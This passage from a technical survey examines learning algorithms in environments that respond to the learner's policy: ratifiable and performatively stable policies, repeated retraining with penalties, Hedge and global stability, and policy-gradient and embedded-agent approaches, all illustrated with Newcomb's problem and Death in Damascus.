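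10 × 2ε(1 − ε) = 20ε(1 − ε)

The ε-greedy learner's expected payoff is the same whichever city he currently favours. It is 1.8 if ε = 0.1 and 0.2 if ε = 0.01, and it tends to 0 as exploration fades. The even mixture earns 5. Over a long period, the learner visits each city half the time, as does a man who tosses a fair coin every day, but Death can nearly always predict where the learner will go next.

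In an NDP, the environment responds to the current policy, so alternating between two policies can earn much less than a single policy that mixes their actions. If Death instead consulted the whole record of the man's visits, the reward would depend on how often he visited each city. Death would go to each city with a probability of about one half, and the man would earn about 5 on average, however long he stayed in one place.

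A learner whose policy keeps changing can also earn much more than it would at the equilibrium. In loss-averse rock, paper, scissors, where a loss costs 10, the even mixture earns −3 on average. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 nearly always plays its favourite move, and an opponent who samples from the same policy nearly always plays that move too, so nearly every round is a tie. The learner earns about −0.09 on average, whichever move is its favourite at the time. Shapley's cycle also earns more than the equilibrium, and Biggar and Papadimitriou mention a game devised by Jordan in which the replicator dynamic can approach a cycle with much better payoffs than the equilibrium.

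### When even the frequencies keep changing

Bell and colleagues believe that in loss-averse rock, paper, scissors, an ε-greedy learner does not even have limit action frequencies, but their three theorems can't settle the question. Theorem 7 allows any division among the three moves, because always playing any one of them earns 0. Theorem 8 also allows any division, because the move that beats the current favourite earns 1 when explored. Theorem 9 rules out playing a single move nearly all the time, but nothing else. For example, if the learner nearly always played rock, paper would earn 1 when explored and 0 once it became the favourite, which is no less than rock earns.

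To support their belief, Bell and colleagues plotted the expected direction of change for every possible record of past favourites. If rock has mostly been the favourite, paper tends to have the highest average reward, so the learner plays it more. No point on the plot seemed to attract the learner. They also ran the learner five times with ε = 0.01, using Q-values that averaged all past rewards, and tracked the share of rounds in which it had played rock. In all five runs, the learner kept switching favourites, and the cycles grew longer.

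A calculation that ignores chance, and is not in the 2021 paper, suggests that each action stays the favourite for about ten times as long as the one before it. Suppose the learner's favourite was rock and is now paper. Each exploratory trial of scissors lost 10 while rock was the favourite, but gains 1 now that paper is. The average for scissors therefore recovers only once paper has been the favourite for about ten times as many rounds as rock was. Scissors then stays the favourite for about ten times as long as paper did. At that rate, the current favourite makes up about 90% of all actions taken so far by the end of its period. Its share then falls to about 9% by the end of the next period and 1% by the end of the one after that, so the frequencies never settle.

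Mathematicians have proved that a closely related process, the continuous-time version of fictitious play, behaves this way. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) considers versions of rock, paper, scissors in which losses are large enough compared with wins, as they are in the loss-averse game. From every starting point except the equilibrium, the process approaches a triangular cycle of the kind that Benaïm and colleagues found. For the payoffs here, the three moves have shares of about 90%, 9% and 1% at the triangle's corners, the same as in the calculation for the ε-greedy learner.

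The proof does not apply directly to the ε-greedy learner, because a fictitious player calculates every move's payoff from the record of past play, while the ε-greedy learner estimates payoffs from the random rewards of its own trials. Bell and colleagues could not prove that the learner's frequencies fail to converge. They also kept ε fixed at 0.01 in their experiments, whereas the three theorems apply only when exploration falls toward zero.

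As with the softmax learners, five runs are weak evidence, especially because each new cycle takes far more rounds than all the earlier ones combined. Cycles in Shapley's games lengthen much more slowly, but even they require long simulations. In an example from *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022), one player used her second action in 60% of the first 100,000 rounds, but in only 6% of the first million.

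## Performative reinforcement learning: stable policies, 2020 to 2026

A second group of researchers arrived at ratifiable policies from supervised learning rather than from Newcomb's problem. In supervised learning, a program learns to make predictions from examples. The researchers started from the observation that a prediction can change what it predicts. For instance, a bank's credit model affects what applicants tell the bank.

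### Predictions that change their own data

Juan Perdomo and three colleagues formalized this problem in 2020 and named it performative prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) restates the framework's definitions and main results. The learner deploys a model, people respond to it, and the learner then receives data from a distribution that depends on the model. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would predict better on the data that result from deploying the original model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that result from deploying that other model.

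Developers who notice that their data have shifted usually retrain the model on the new data. A model is performatively stable if this retraining leaves it unchanged. Suppose an app predicts how long a road will take to drive, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. A prediction of *x* minutes leads to a trip of 60 − *x*/2 minutes. If the app starts with 20 and retrains after each round, its predictions are 20, 50, 35, 42.5 and so on, approaching 40. At 40 the prediction is correct, so retraining changes nothing. If drivers react more strongly, so that the trip takes 100 − 1.5*x* minutes, a prediction of 40 is still stable, but an app that starts with 30 moves to 55, then 17.5, then 73.75, getting further from 40 each time.

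The 2020 theorem covers the first case. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if the error measure is sufficiently curved and small changes in the model cause small enough changes in the data. With squared error, as in this example, the data must change by less than the prediction does.

If people's response jumps, there may be no stable model. In an example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Death causes the same problem when he knows the man's exact odds and always goes to the likelier city. Farina and Perdomo point out that such jumps occur in practice because institutions often act on a threshold. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the students' actual chance changes abruptly at that cutoff.

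### The same condition under another name

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the framework to Markov decision processes. In their model, each policy π leads to its own MDP, M(π), with transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in M(π), and M(π) is what the 2021 model calls the induced MDP. The two definitions compare as follows:

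| | Strongly ratifiable policy | Performatively stable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π) | P_π and r_π |
| Held fixed during the test | the response to π | the response to π |
| Requirement | every action the policy takes has the highest action value | no other policy earns more from the starting states |
| States that count | a chosen set of states, which may include all of them | those that affect what a policy can earn from the start |

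In problems with one state, the two conditions are identical. With more states, they can differ in what they require of the policy in states it never visits. Suppose a learner starts in a hall, where it can either take a reward and stop or enter a room. In the room it can take 10 or nothing, and γ = 0.9, so entering is worth 9 to a learner that will take the 10. The environment doesn't respond to the policy.

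Strong ratifiability in every state implies performative stability, which implies strong ratifiability in every state the policy visits. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose the reward in the hall is 20. A policy that takes the 20, but would leave the 10 if it entered the room, is performatively stable because no policy earns more from the hall. But it isn't strongly ratifiable in the room. Now suppose the reward in the hall is 1. A policy that takes the 1 and would leave the 10 is strongly ratifiable in the hall, the only state it visits, because entering the room is worth nothing to a learner that takes nothing there. But it isn't performatively stable, because another policy could earn 9.

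The difference matters more if the environment responds to what the policy would do in unvisited states. In the earlier two-room example, a learner in room A receives 10 with a probability equal to the chance that its policy would leave the 5 in room B. The learner has no decision to make in room A, so if it always starts there, every policy is performatively stable, including the optimal policy, which earns 10 because it would leave the 5. Strong ratifiability in both rooms requires taking the 5, and a policy that would do so earns nothing.

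Mandal and colleagues' method of computing policies gives a third answer. They represent a policy by its occupancy measure, which records the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The measure doesn't determine what the policy does in unvisited states, so they let it choose uniformly at random there. Their learner would leave the 5 half the time and so earn 5.

They use occupancy measures because averaging two optimal policies can produce a worse one. Suppose the reward in the hall is 9. One policy takes it but would leave the 10 if it were in the room, while another enters the room and takes the 10. Both earn 9. A policy that averages their probabilities enters the room half the time and, once there, takes the 10 half the time, so it earns 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 6.75. An average of optimal occupancy measures is always optimal, so Kakutani's theorem guarantees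 a stable one if the environment responds smoothly. Bell and colleagues avoided the problem by considering only policies that are optimal from every state.

As in Newcomb's problem, the stable policy need not be the best one. In an example from the 2023 paper, with the strength of the response set to 0.2, a learner that takes action *a* with probability θ earns 0.5 − 0.2θ from *a* and 0.5 + 0.2θ from *b*. The only stable policy is to always take *b*, which earns 0.5, but taking *a* with probability 0.25 earns 0.525. Farina and Perdomo cite cases in performative prediction where a stable model has the highest error of any model, much as two-boxing earns the least of any policy in Newcomb's problem.

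The two literatures have had little contact. Mandal and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as a possible exception to their claim that nobody had studied performative prediction in sequential decisions. They describe its environment as depending "non-deterministically" on the policy and conclude that the framework has no notion of equilibrium. This seems to be a misreading, because the policy in an NDP exactly determines the transition probabilities and the reward distribution, and a strongly ratifiable policy is an equilibrium in the same sense as a stable one. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues do call the two frameworks similar in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024).

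### Repeated retraining and its penalty

Mandal and colleagues study a learner that deploys a policy, observes the environment's response, computes the policy that would be optimal if that response stayed fixed, and then deploys that new policy. In Newcomb's problem, this learner takes both boxes from the second round on, whatever its first policy was. In Death in Damascus, it never settles, because each new policy always goes to the city that the previous policy favoured less.

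Mandal and colleagues therefore regularize the learner's objective by subtracting a penalty from the expected reward. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries of the occupancy measure. With one state and γ = 0, these entries are the action probabilities, so the penalty is smallest when the actions are equally likely. A learner with this penalty changes its policy gradually as the rewards change, whereas an unpenalized learner would jump from one action to the other.

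Death in Damascus shows how large the penalty must be. Suppose the man has just used probability *p* for Aleppo, and Death has responded. The man now chooses *x* to maximise

x · 10(1 − p) + (1 − x) · 10p − (λ/2)(x² + (1 − x)²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x − 1/2 = −(10/λ)(p − 1/2)

as long as *x* stays between 0 and 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the even mixture by −10/λ, so the policy converges only if λ is greater than 10:

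| λ | Probability of Aleppo in successive rounds |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6, 0.45, 0.525, 0.488, 0.506 |
| 10 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 0, 1 |

The general theorem relies on a sensitivity assumption, which is stronger than the continuity that Bell and colleagues need to prove that a ratifiable policy exists. When the occupancy measure changes by some amount, the rewards may change by at most ε_r times that amount and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times that amount. With S states, retraining converges if

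λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S · ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

This condition is sufficient but much stronger than necessary. If we rescale the payoffs in Death in Damascus to lie between 0 and 1, then ε_r = 1 and ε_p = 0, and the theorem requires λ > 24, although any λ > 1 is enough. At γ = 0.9 the last factor alone multiplies the requirement by 10,000.

A large penalty also changes which policy the learner settles on. In the asymmetric version, where meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5, the ratifiable probability of going there is 2/3. With the penalty, the resting point is (10 + λ)/(15 + 2λ). Retraining converges only if λ is above 7.5, which puts the resting point below 0.584. In Newcomb's problem, a learner with λ = 20 settles on taking one box with probability 0.375 and earns about 6.9, more than the 5 it would earn without the penalty. Softmax at a fixed temperature had a similar effect. Mandal and colleagues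 prove that the penalized learner comes close to a truly stable policy, but their bound on the remaining error goes to zero only as the environment's sensitivity does.

The theorem also assumes at first that the learner knows the new environment completely. A learner that has only samples must collect them with the policy it has just deployed. For this case, Mandal and colleagues prove convergence given enough samples, assuming that the deployed policy visits every state and action the next policy will use, and visits them often enough. This assumption serves the same purpose as endless exploration does for a value-based learner.

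The experiments tested retraining in a small grid world, where one agent steers an actor towards a goal and other agents may overrule its moves at a cost. The other agents choose by a softmax rule, so the experimenters could control how abruptly they respond. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the response was very abrupt. With a less abrupt response, it converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ grew.

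### Environments that adjust gradually

Drivers and users often take time to adapt to a new policy. Rank and colleagues let each round's environment depend on the previous environment as well as the current policy. If the learner kept one policy, the environment would approach a limit. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the limiting environment it produces.

They compare three methods. The first retrains after every round. The second, delayed retraining, keeps each policy for *k* rounds and then retrains on data from the last one. Their own method, mixed delayed retraining, uses data from all *k* rounds but takes more from the later ones. In 20 trials on a version of the grid world, the mixed method converged fastest. It did so even when the environment adjusted almost at once, which surprised them, since older data should be of little use there. They think the method benefited because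 more samples meant less noise.

Their guarantees favour waiting if the environment changes slowly, because the two delayed methods then need a smaller penalty. But these conditions are only sufficient, and waiting can also increase the penalty needed. Suppose Death moves his odds only halfway towards the man's current odds each day. If the man retrains daily, each round multiplies Death's distance from the even mixture by (1/2)(1 − 10/λ), so λ only has to exceed 3.33. If the man keeps each policy until Death has fully adjusted, λ must exceed 10 again, because waiting removes the dampening effect of Death's slow adjustment on the overshooting.

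### Mixtures of models

All of these results require the environment to respond smoothly and weakly, or the learner to accept a penalty. For performative prediction, Farina and Perdomo remove this requirement by letting the learner draw a model at random from several. People respond to the model it draws. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average error on the data that the mixture produces.

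Their theorem concerns *no-regret* algorithms. A learner's regret is its total error minus the total error that the best single model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same data. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret per round falling towards zero, even if an adversary sees each model before choosing the data. The proof is short:

1. The learner deploys T models in turn and receives one data point in response to each.
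2. On these T points, no single model beats the learner by more than the average regret.
3. Each point is a fair sample of the response to its own model, so the sampling errors average out to zero.
4. In expectation, then, no single model beats an even mixture of the T deployed models by more than the average regret.

The algorithm's guarantee holds however abruptly people respond to the deployed model, because it holds even when an adversary chooses the data. Standard methods such as gradient descent have this guarantee when the loss function is convex. The same argument covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

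The forecast that jumps at 1/2 shows the difference this makes. A learner that starts from a forecast of 1/2 and retrains on all past outcomes forecasts 1/2, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. The outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, and the forecasts approach 1/2, which is the best single forecast for that record. Retraining on the latest outcome alone gives forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1. An even mixture of 0 and 1 isn't stable, because both forecasts are always wrong by 1, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would have been wrong by 1/2 on the same data.

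Randomizing also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient general method. Their follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), shows that under the older, stricter conditions a stable mixture can be converted into a single stable model.

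### Local and global stability

In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks whether mixtures help as much when the learner chooses policies. The learner draws a policy at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. The *global gap* of a mixture is the most that any single policy could gain on average by acting in the environments produced by the mixture's draws, without changing them. A mixture is globally stable if this gap is at most zero.

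The difficulty comes from the states that a rival would visit. In a fixed MDP, the gain from switching from π to π′ is

(1/(1 − γ)) · Σ_s d_π′(s) · Σ_a [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] · q_π(a | s)

where d_π′(s) is the share of discounted time that π′ spends in state *s*. When the transition probabilities respond to the learner, these shares change from round to round. Mandal therefore defines a *local gap*, which replaces d_π′(s) with the share of time that the deployed policy itself spends in *s*. For a single policy, a local gap of zero means exactly that the policy is strongly ratifiable on the states it visits. The policy in the hall that takes 1 and would leave 10 in the room passes the local test and fails the global one.

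An algorithm named Hedge makes the local gap small. It starts with equal probabilities, and after each round it updates them in every state by

π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) · exp(η · w_t(s) · q_t(a | s))

Here q_t(a | s) is the action value given the current policy, w_t(s) is the share of time the policy spends in the state, and η is a step size. After T rounds with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the local gap of an even mixture of the deployed policies is at most

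(1/(1 − γ)²) · √(S · ln A / (2T))

if η suits the planned number of rounds. Four times as many rounds halve the bound. There is no assumption about how the environment responds, because Hedge's regret in each state is small for any sequence of payoffs, and the local gap is just a sum of these regrets.

No algorithm can do the same for the global gap. Mandal proves this with a *survival chain*, an example he credits to the AI model Fable 5. A learner must pass through H stages to reach a lasting reward. At each stage, one of two actions is safe and the other fails with probability 2ε. The safe action is the same at every stage, and the environment sets it to whichever one gives the deployed policy the lower chance of survival.

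Let H = 10 and ε = 0.1. A learner that mixes evenly survives each stage with probability 0.9, so it survives the whole chain with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. No policy does better, given the environment's response. Suppose the learner has two rivals, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. In any environment the learner meets, one rival survives for certain and the other survives with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, so their average survival probability is about 0.55. Whatever mixture the learner uses, at least one of these rivals would therefore have done much better on average.

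The local test misses this because it changes behaviour at only one stage at a time. If each action is safe in half of the rounds, switching at a single stage gains nothing on average. A rival policy gains only by making the same choice at every stage, so that it is right at all of them or wrong at all of them. Mandal shows that some mixtures have a local gap arbitrarily close to zero.

The example depends on the survival probabilities changing abruptly with the policy. In a continuous environment, Bell and colleagues' existence theorem guarantees a policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state, and this policy alone has a global gap of zero. If the survival probabilities changed smoothly, and each action gave a 0.9 probability of survival when the learner mixed evenly, the even mixture would be globally stable. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a policy.

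Mandal can bound the global gap if the transition probabilities stay near a fixed reference. For every state, action and policy, the absolute differences from the reference must add up to at most some number *c*. Jumps within that range are allowed, and the rewards can respond in any way. A version of Hedge without the weights w_t(s) then achieves a global gap of at most

(1/(1 − γ)²) · √(ln A / (2T)) + γc/(1 − γ)³

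More rounds don't reduce the second term. It is zero if only the rewards respond to the policy, and otherwise it grows quickly with γ. At γ = 0.9 it is 900*c*, while no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the guarantee rules nothing out once *c* exceeds about 0.011.

Mandal's lower bound of γc/(8(1 − γ)) applies to a learner with limited data, so it only partly supports his claim that some floor on the global gap is unavoidable. With 20 actions and *c* = 0.1, the limit is 83 trajectories. With unlimited data, the two-stage survival chain has a floor that no mixture can get below, but that floor is proportional to *c*² rather than *c*. How low the global gap can go with unlimited data is therefore still open.

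### Stable mixtures and learners that never settle

The 2021 results on unsettled learners describe how often such a learner takes each action, while the global gap measures what it could have earned by acting differently. The two can give quite different impressions of the same learner.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always pays 5 more than taking one, so the global gap is 5 times the average probability of taking one box. The ε-greedy learner that keeps returning to one box, with ε = 0.01, earns about 9.9, but its gap of about 4.9 makes it unstable by this standard. Hedge drives the gap to zero and therefore ends up earning about 5, roughly half as much.

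Hedge does much better than ε-greedy in the asymmetric Death in Damascus. A man who goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3 earns 6.67 whatever odds Death uses, while one who goes with probability *p* earns 6.67 − 15(*p* − 2/3)² when Death's odds match his policy. The global gap is therefore at least 15 times the average squared distance of his policies from 2/3. After 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound guarantees that his average reward is within 0.06 of the optimum and that the typical distance of his policies from 2/3 is also at most about 0.06. An ε-greedy learner whose exploration fades cannot stay near 2/3.

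A stable mixture can also consist entirely of policies that are not ratifiable. In loss-averse rock, paper, scissors, suppose the learner picks one of the three moves at random each day and plays it all day, and the opponent copies the day's policy. Every round is a tie, so the learner earns 0. Any single policy would earn −3 on average against the same opponents, so the mixture is globally stable. Yet on a day when the opponent plays rock, the learner would earn 1 by playing paper. The global test misses this because it only compares the mixture with alternatives that use the same policy every day.

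Hedge also needs far more information than the value-based learners in the 2021 theorems, which receive only one reward at a time, for the action they took. Every round, Hedge needs the current value of every action in every state. It can estimate these values from samples, but only if it can start from any state and try any action while the environment still responds to the deployed policy.

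## Learners that evaluate whole policies

In Newcomb's problem, a value-based learner that settles on taking both boxes earns 5, half what it would earn by always taking one box. To reach and keep the better policy, it has to account for how the predictor responds to its policy. Some proposed methods measure what whole policies earn. Others give the agent a model of the predictor's response, or change what it believes about its own choice.

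### Why adjusting the policy directly is not enough

Let *p* again be the probability of taking one box. The expected reward is 5 + 5*p*. Its slope, +5, is the sum of a direct effect of −5 and a response effect of +10. A learner that holds the predictor's response fixed accounts for only the direct effect.

Bell and colleagues' theorems cover learners that choose by estimated action values. Policy-gradient methods instead change the policy's probabilities directly, in small steps that seem to raise the expected reward. The standard method relies on each action's *advantage*, which is its action value minus the policy's average reward. At *p* = 1/2, one box is worth 5, both boxes are worth 10 and the policy earns 7.5. Taking one box therefore has an advantage of −2.5 and taking both has an advantage of +2.5, so the learner shifts towards taking both. It shifts the same way at every other *p*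 and ends up at the ratifiable policy, as a Q-learner would.

Even the true slope shows only which small changes to the policy would help. In the Coordination Game, the expected reward is 3*p*² − 2*p* + 1, where *p* is the probability of playing *a*. Its slope, 6*p* − 2, is negative when *p* is below 1/3, so a learner that starts at *p* = 0.2 and follows the slope ends up always playing *b*. It earns 1, although always playing *a* would earn 2. A method that is guaranteed to find the best policy therefore needs a further assumption about how the reward varies with the policy.

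### Adding the response to the gradient

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive a gradient that includes the environment's response. They state it as the expected value of

Σ γ^t [ A(s_t, a_t) · (∇log π(a_t | s_t) + ∇log P_π(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)) + ∇r_π(s_t, a_t) ]

Here A is the advantage, P_π and r_π are the transition probabilities and rewards under the policy π, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The ∇log π term is the standard policy gradient. In Newcomb's problem, it contributes −5 per unit of *p*. The payoffs of both choices rise by 10 per unit of *p*, so the ∇r_π term contributes +10. The total is +5, which is the true slope.

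Their opening example is a bank that uses a credit score cutoff to decide on loans. The bank's approval rate changes the average score of later applicants, so the best cutoff for today's applicants may not be the best one for later ones.

The method needs more information than a value-based learner does. When a Newcomb learner takes both boxes and gets 15, it observes that reward but not how the reward would have changed if *p* had been slightly higher. Basu and colleagues' algorithm uses the rates at which rewards and transitions change with the policy in its estimate, so someone has to supply a model of those changes. In the case they analyse most fully, they assume that each action's reward is proportional to the policy's parameter for that action, within fixed limits.

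The formula also seems to contain a mistake that matters when transition probabilities depend on the policy. It multiplies the change in the next state's probability by the advantage of the action just taken, but it should multiply by the discounted value of the next state. The advantage doesn't depend on which state comes next, and the changes in the next-state probabilities sum to zero, so the term as written always averages to zero.

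Suppose the learner in the two-room example always starts in room A, where it has only one action. The environment then moves it to a room containing 10 with a probability equal to the chance that its policy would leave the 5 in room B. Because room A has only one action, the advantage there is 0, so the printed formula gives the learner no reason to leave the 5. The algorithm itself may avoid this mistake, because it estimates advantages from the rewards that actually followed, which depend on the next state.

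Basu and colleagues prove that their method gets within a certain distance of the optimal reward, but their bound on that distance doesn't shrink to zero with more steps. In the case they analyse most fully, the remaining bound is R/(1 − γ) for rewards between −R and R. The total discounted reward lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so the method could fall short of the optimum by half the range. The bound grows with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. For Newcomb's problem it is at least 40, although the best and worst policies differ by only 5. A learner that followed the correct slope would still reach one-boxing, because the slope is +5 everywhere, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

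They ran each method for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds. The new method reached an average return of about 18, while Mandal and colleagues' repeated retraining stayed near 0. Retraining is designed to find a stable policy, so its lower return isn't surprising. The new method's policy was still changing at the end of the runs.

### Trying out nearby policies

In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) measure the effect of the environment's response to a policy instead of modelling it. Their learner picks a small random change to its policy, runs the policy with that change and then with the opposite one, and compares what the two earn. The environment responds to each policy while it runs, so the comparison includes the response. In Newcomb's problem, a learner at *p* = 0.5 can find the slope without knowing anything about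 the predictor. It might try 0.51 and 0.49, which earn 7.55 and 7.45 on average. Dividing the difference in earnings, 0.10, by the difference in *p*, 0.02, gives the true slope of +5.

The learner averages over many random changes to its policy and identifies, for each state, the action whose probability is most worth raising. It then moves its policy slightly towards one that nearly always takes that action in that state. It keeps every probability above a fixed minimum so that it can always try both raising and lowering each one.

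Measuring such small differences takes a lot of data. At *p* = 0.5, the reward from one round has a standard deviation of about 5.6, so the learner would have to use each of the two policies for about 25,000 rounds before the expected difference of 0.10 was twice its standard error. If it compared *p* = 0.6 with *p* = 0.4 instead, it would need only about 240 rounds of each. But if the reward varies with the policy in a more complicated way, comparing policies that are far apart can give the wrong slope.

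Chen and Huang prove that the number of policies the learner has to evaluate grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. Halving ε therefore takes about 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation must also be about four times as accurate, which takes about 16 times as many rounds if the learner averages independent rewards, so the total number of rounds grows about 256-fold.

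Their guarantee also relies on a bonus of λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities. If the bonus is large enough compared with the environment's sensitivity, a policy with no upward slope towards any other policy must be the best one, counting the bonus. They also assume that the environment responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough.

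In the Coordination Game, λ = 1.5 is large enough that a learner following the slope reaches *p* = 0.91 from any starting point and earns about 1.66. However, the theorem's general formula requires a λ of about 8.9. With a bonus that large, the best policy is *p* = 0.53, which earns only about 0.79.

In Newcomb's problem, any positive λ works, because the expected reward is a straight line. The learner settles on

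p = 1 / (1 + exp(−5/λ))

This is the formula for a softmax value-based learner at temperature λ, with the sign of the 5 reversed:

| λ or temperature | Value-based learner: chance of one box | Reward | Whole-policy learner: chance of one box | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 5.03 | 0.993 | 9.97 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 6.34 | 0.73 | 8.66 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 6.89 | 0.62 | 8.11 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 7.44 | 0.51 | 7.56 |

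Lowering the temperature makes the value-based learner worse, while lowering λ makes the whole-policy learner better.

Chen and Huang tested their method in a simulation with five states and four actions, in which each action's reward equals the probability with which the policy takes it. Always taking the same action earns 1 per step, while choosing at random earns 0.25, the lowest possible average. Repeated retraining started from the random policy and stayed there because that policy is stable. Their method found much better policies.

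But the theorem does not cover this success. The four actions are interchangeable under the random policy, so the true slope there is zero as well. If λ had been large enough for the theorem to apply, the random policy would have been the best one. The learner probably left the random policy because it always moves a fixed fraction of the way towards some action, however small the measured slope.

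The run also required about 800,000 policy evaluations, which the program computed from a known model of the environment. A car company that had to wait for other drivers to get used to each new driving style could evaluate only a tiny fraction as many policies.

A learner can try fewer policies if it generalises from those it has already tried. In 2020, Jean Harb and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a policy's expected reward from the action probabilities it gives in a set of sample states. They could then improve a policy by following the slope of the network's predictions, without running any new policies. In 2021, Francesco Faccio and colleagues introduced value functions that also take the policy's parameters as input. Both groups worked on ordinary control tasks, in which the environment doesn't respond to the policy itself.

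In principle, such a network could also learn the response if its training data came from running policies in an environment that responds to them. If *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.6 earned 6 and 8 in Newcomb's problem, a straight line through these results would correctly predict 10 for *p* = 1. But the prediction could be badly wrong if the response jumps. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only when *p* is above 1/2, and the learner has only tried lower values. Those policies earn 5 − 5*p*, so a line fitted to their results would wrongly predict that *p* = 0 is best.

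### Planning for the worst case

Aryal and colleagues' agent compares whole policies using infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to make decisions when an agent cannot express its uncertainty as probabilities. The agent calculates the reward for each candidate policy under each of its hypotheses, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

For example, suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process picks new probabilities before every play. The agent plays the second machine because its worst case, 0.4, is better than the first machine's, 0.3. It would keep doing so even if the first machine had paid out more often so far, since past results need not predict the next play.

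In the Newcomb experiment, where the boxes hold 1 and 10, a predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and forecasts one box with probability (2α − 1)*p* + 1 − α. The policy's expected reward is then

11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p

This rises with *p* if α is above 0.55, which is why the agent took one box above that accuracy. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 1. At α = 0.6, they earn 6 and 5.

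The worst-case rule made no difference to the agent's choices. The agent knew the payoffs and α in advance, so any program that maximised the formula above would have chosen the same policies. If the agent had known only that α was between 0.5 and 1, the rule would have led it to toss a coin between taking one box and taking both, because the coin toss earns 5.5 whatever α is, while always taking one box earns only 5 if α is 0.5. Against a perfect predictor, the agent would then get 5.5, when always taking one box would have earned it 10.

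The experiment also doesn't compare the agent with an ordinary learner in Newcomb's problem. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian learners only on slot machines that don't respond to the policy. On some of these machines, the arm that pays out more often also has a small chance of costing the player 1,000. When 99% of the machines were of this kind and the Bayesian learner started with a 99% probability that its machine was safe, its median shortfall from the best policy was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

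With a correct starting belief, the same Bayesian learner did just as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of the machines were safe, its median shortfall was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. So the worst-case rule helps when a learner's assumptions are badly wrong and hurts when they are right. The comparison isn't evidence that the infra-Bayesian agent would do better than an ordinary learner against a predictor.

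### Treating one's own action as evidence

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study learning agents that regard themselves as part of the world they are learning about. An ordinary Bayesian learner predicts what it will observe after each action it might take. An *embedded* agent also predicts its own actions, using the same set of beliefs, so its actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

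In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent thinks its twin will match its choice with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better if *q* is above 5/6. Comparing the options this way is evidential reasoning, which Oesterheld also found in agents that repeat what has worked well in the past.

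Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is related to that of others. Some of these beliefs can be wrong. An agent that expects its twin to defect whatever it does will defect too, and if it never cooperates, it may never find out that the twin would have cooperated too. A value-based learner that stops exploring has a similar weakness. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents reach a plain *embedded equilibrium*, in which their policies are best given how similar they really are.

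The proof requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true description of the world, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This is hard to satisfy because the true description includes other agents, whose own hypotheses describe the agent. Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that meet the condition by considering every computable world and giving simpler ones a higher starting probability. These agents are idealised, and no real computer could run one exactly. Because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, each agent expects from the outset that others will resemble it.

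A further difficulty is that, if a predictor reads the agent's policy, the agent's action is evidence about the opaque box only while the agent is uncertain about that policy. Once the agent knows that it takes one box with probability 0.9, its choice gives it no further evidence about the forecast, and taking both boxes looks better by 5. Eells and Huttegger similarly relied on self-knowledge to argue that evidential reasoners would end up taking both boxes.

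### A chooser who may be the simulation

Even a causal reasoner can favour taking one box if she thinks she might be the predictor's simulation of her. Suppose the opaque box holds 10 when filled and the transparent box holds 5. If she is the real chooser, taking one box costs her 5, which is the direct effect. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, which is worth 10 to the real chooser. This is the response effect. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, taking one box is better by (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 in expectation, half of the true slope. The argument assumes that a simulated chooser cares about what the real one wins.

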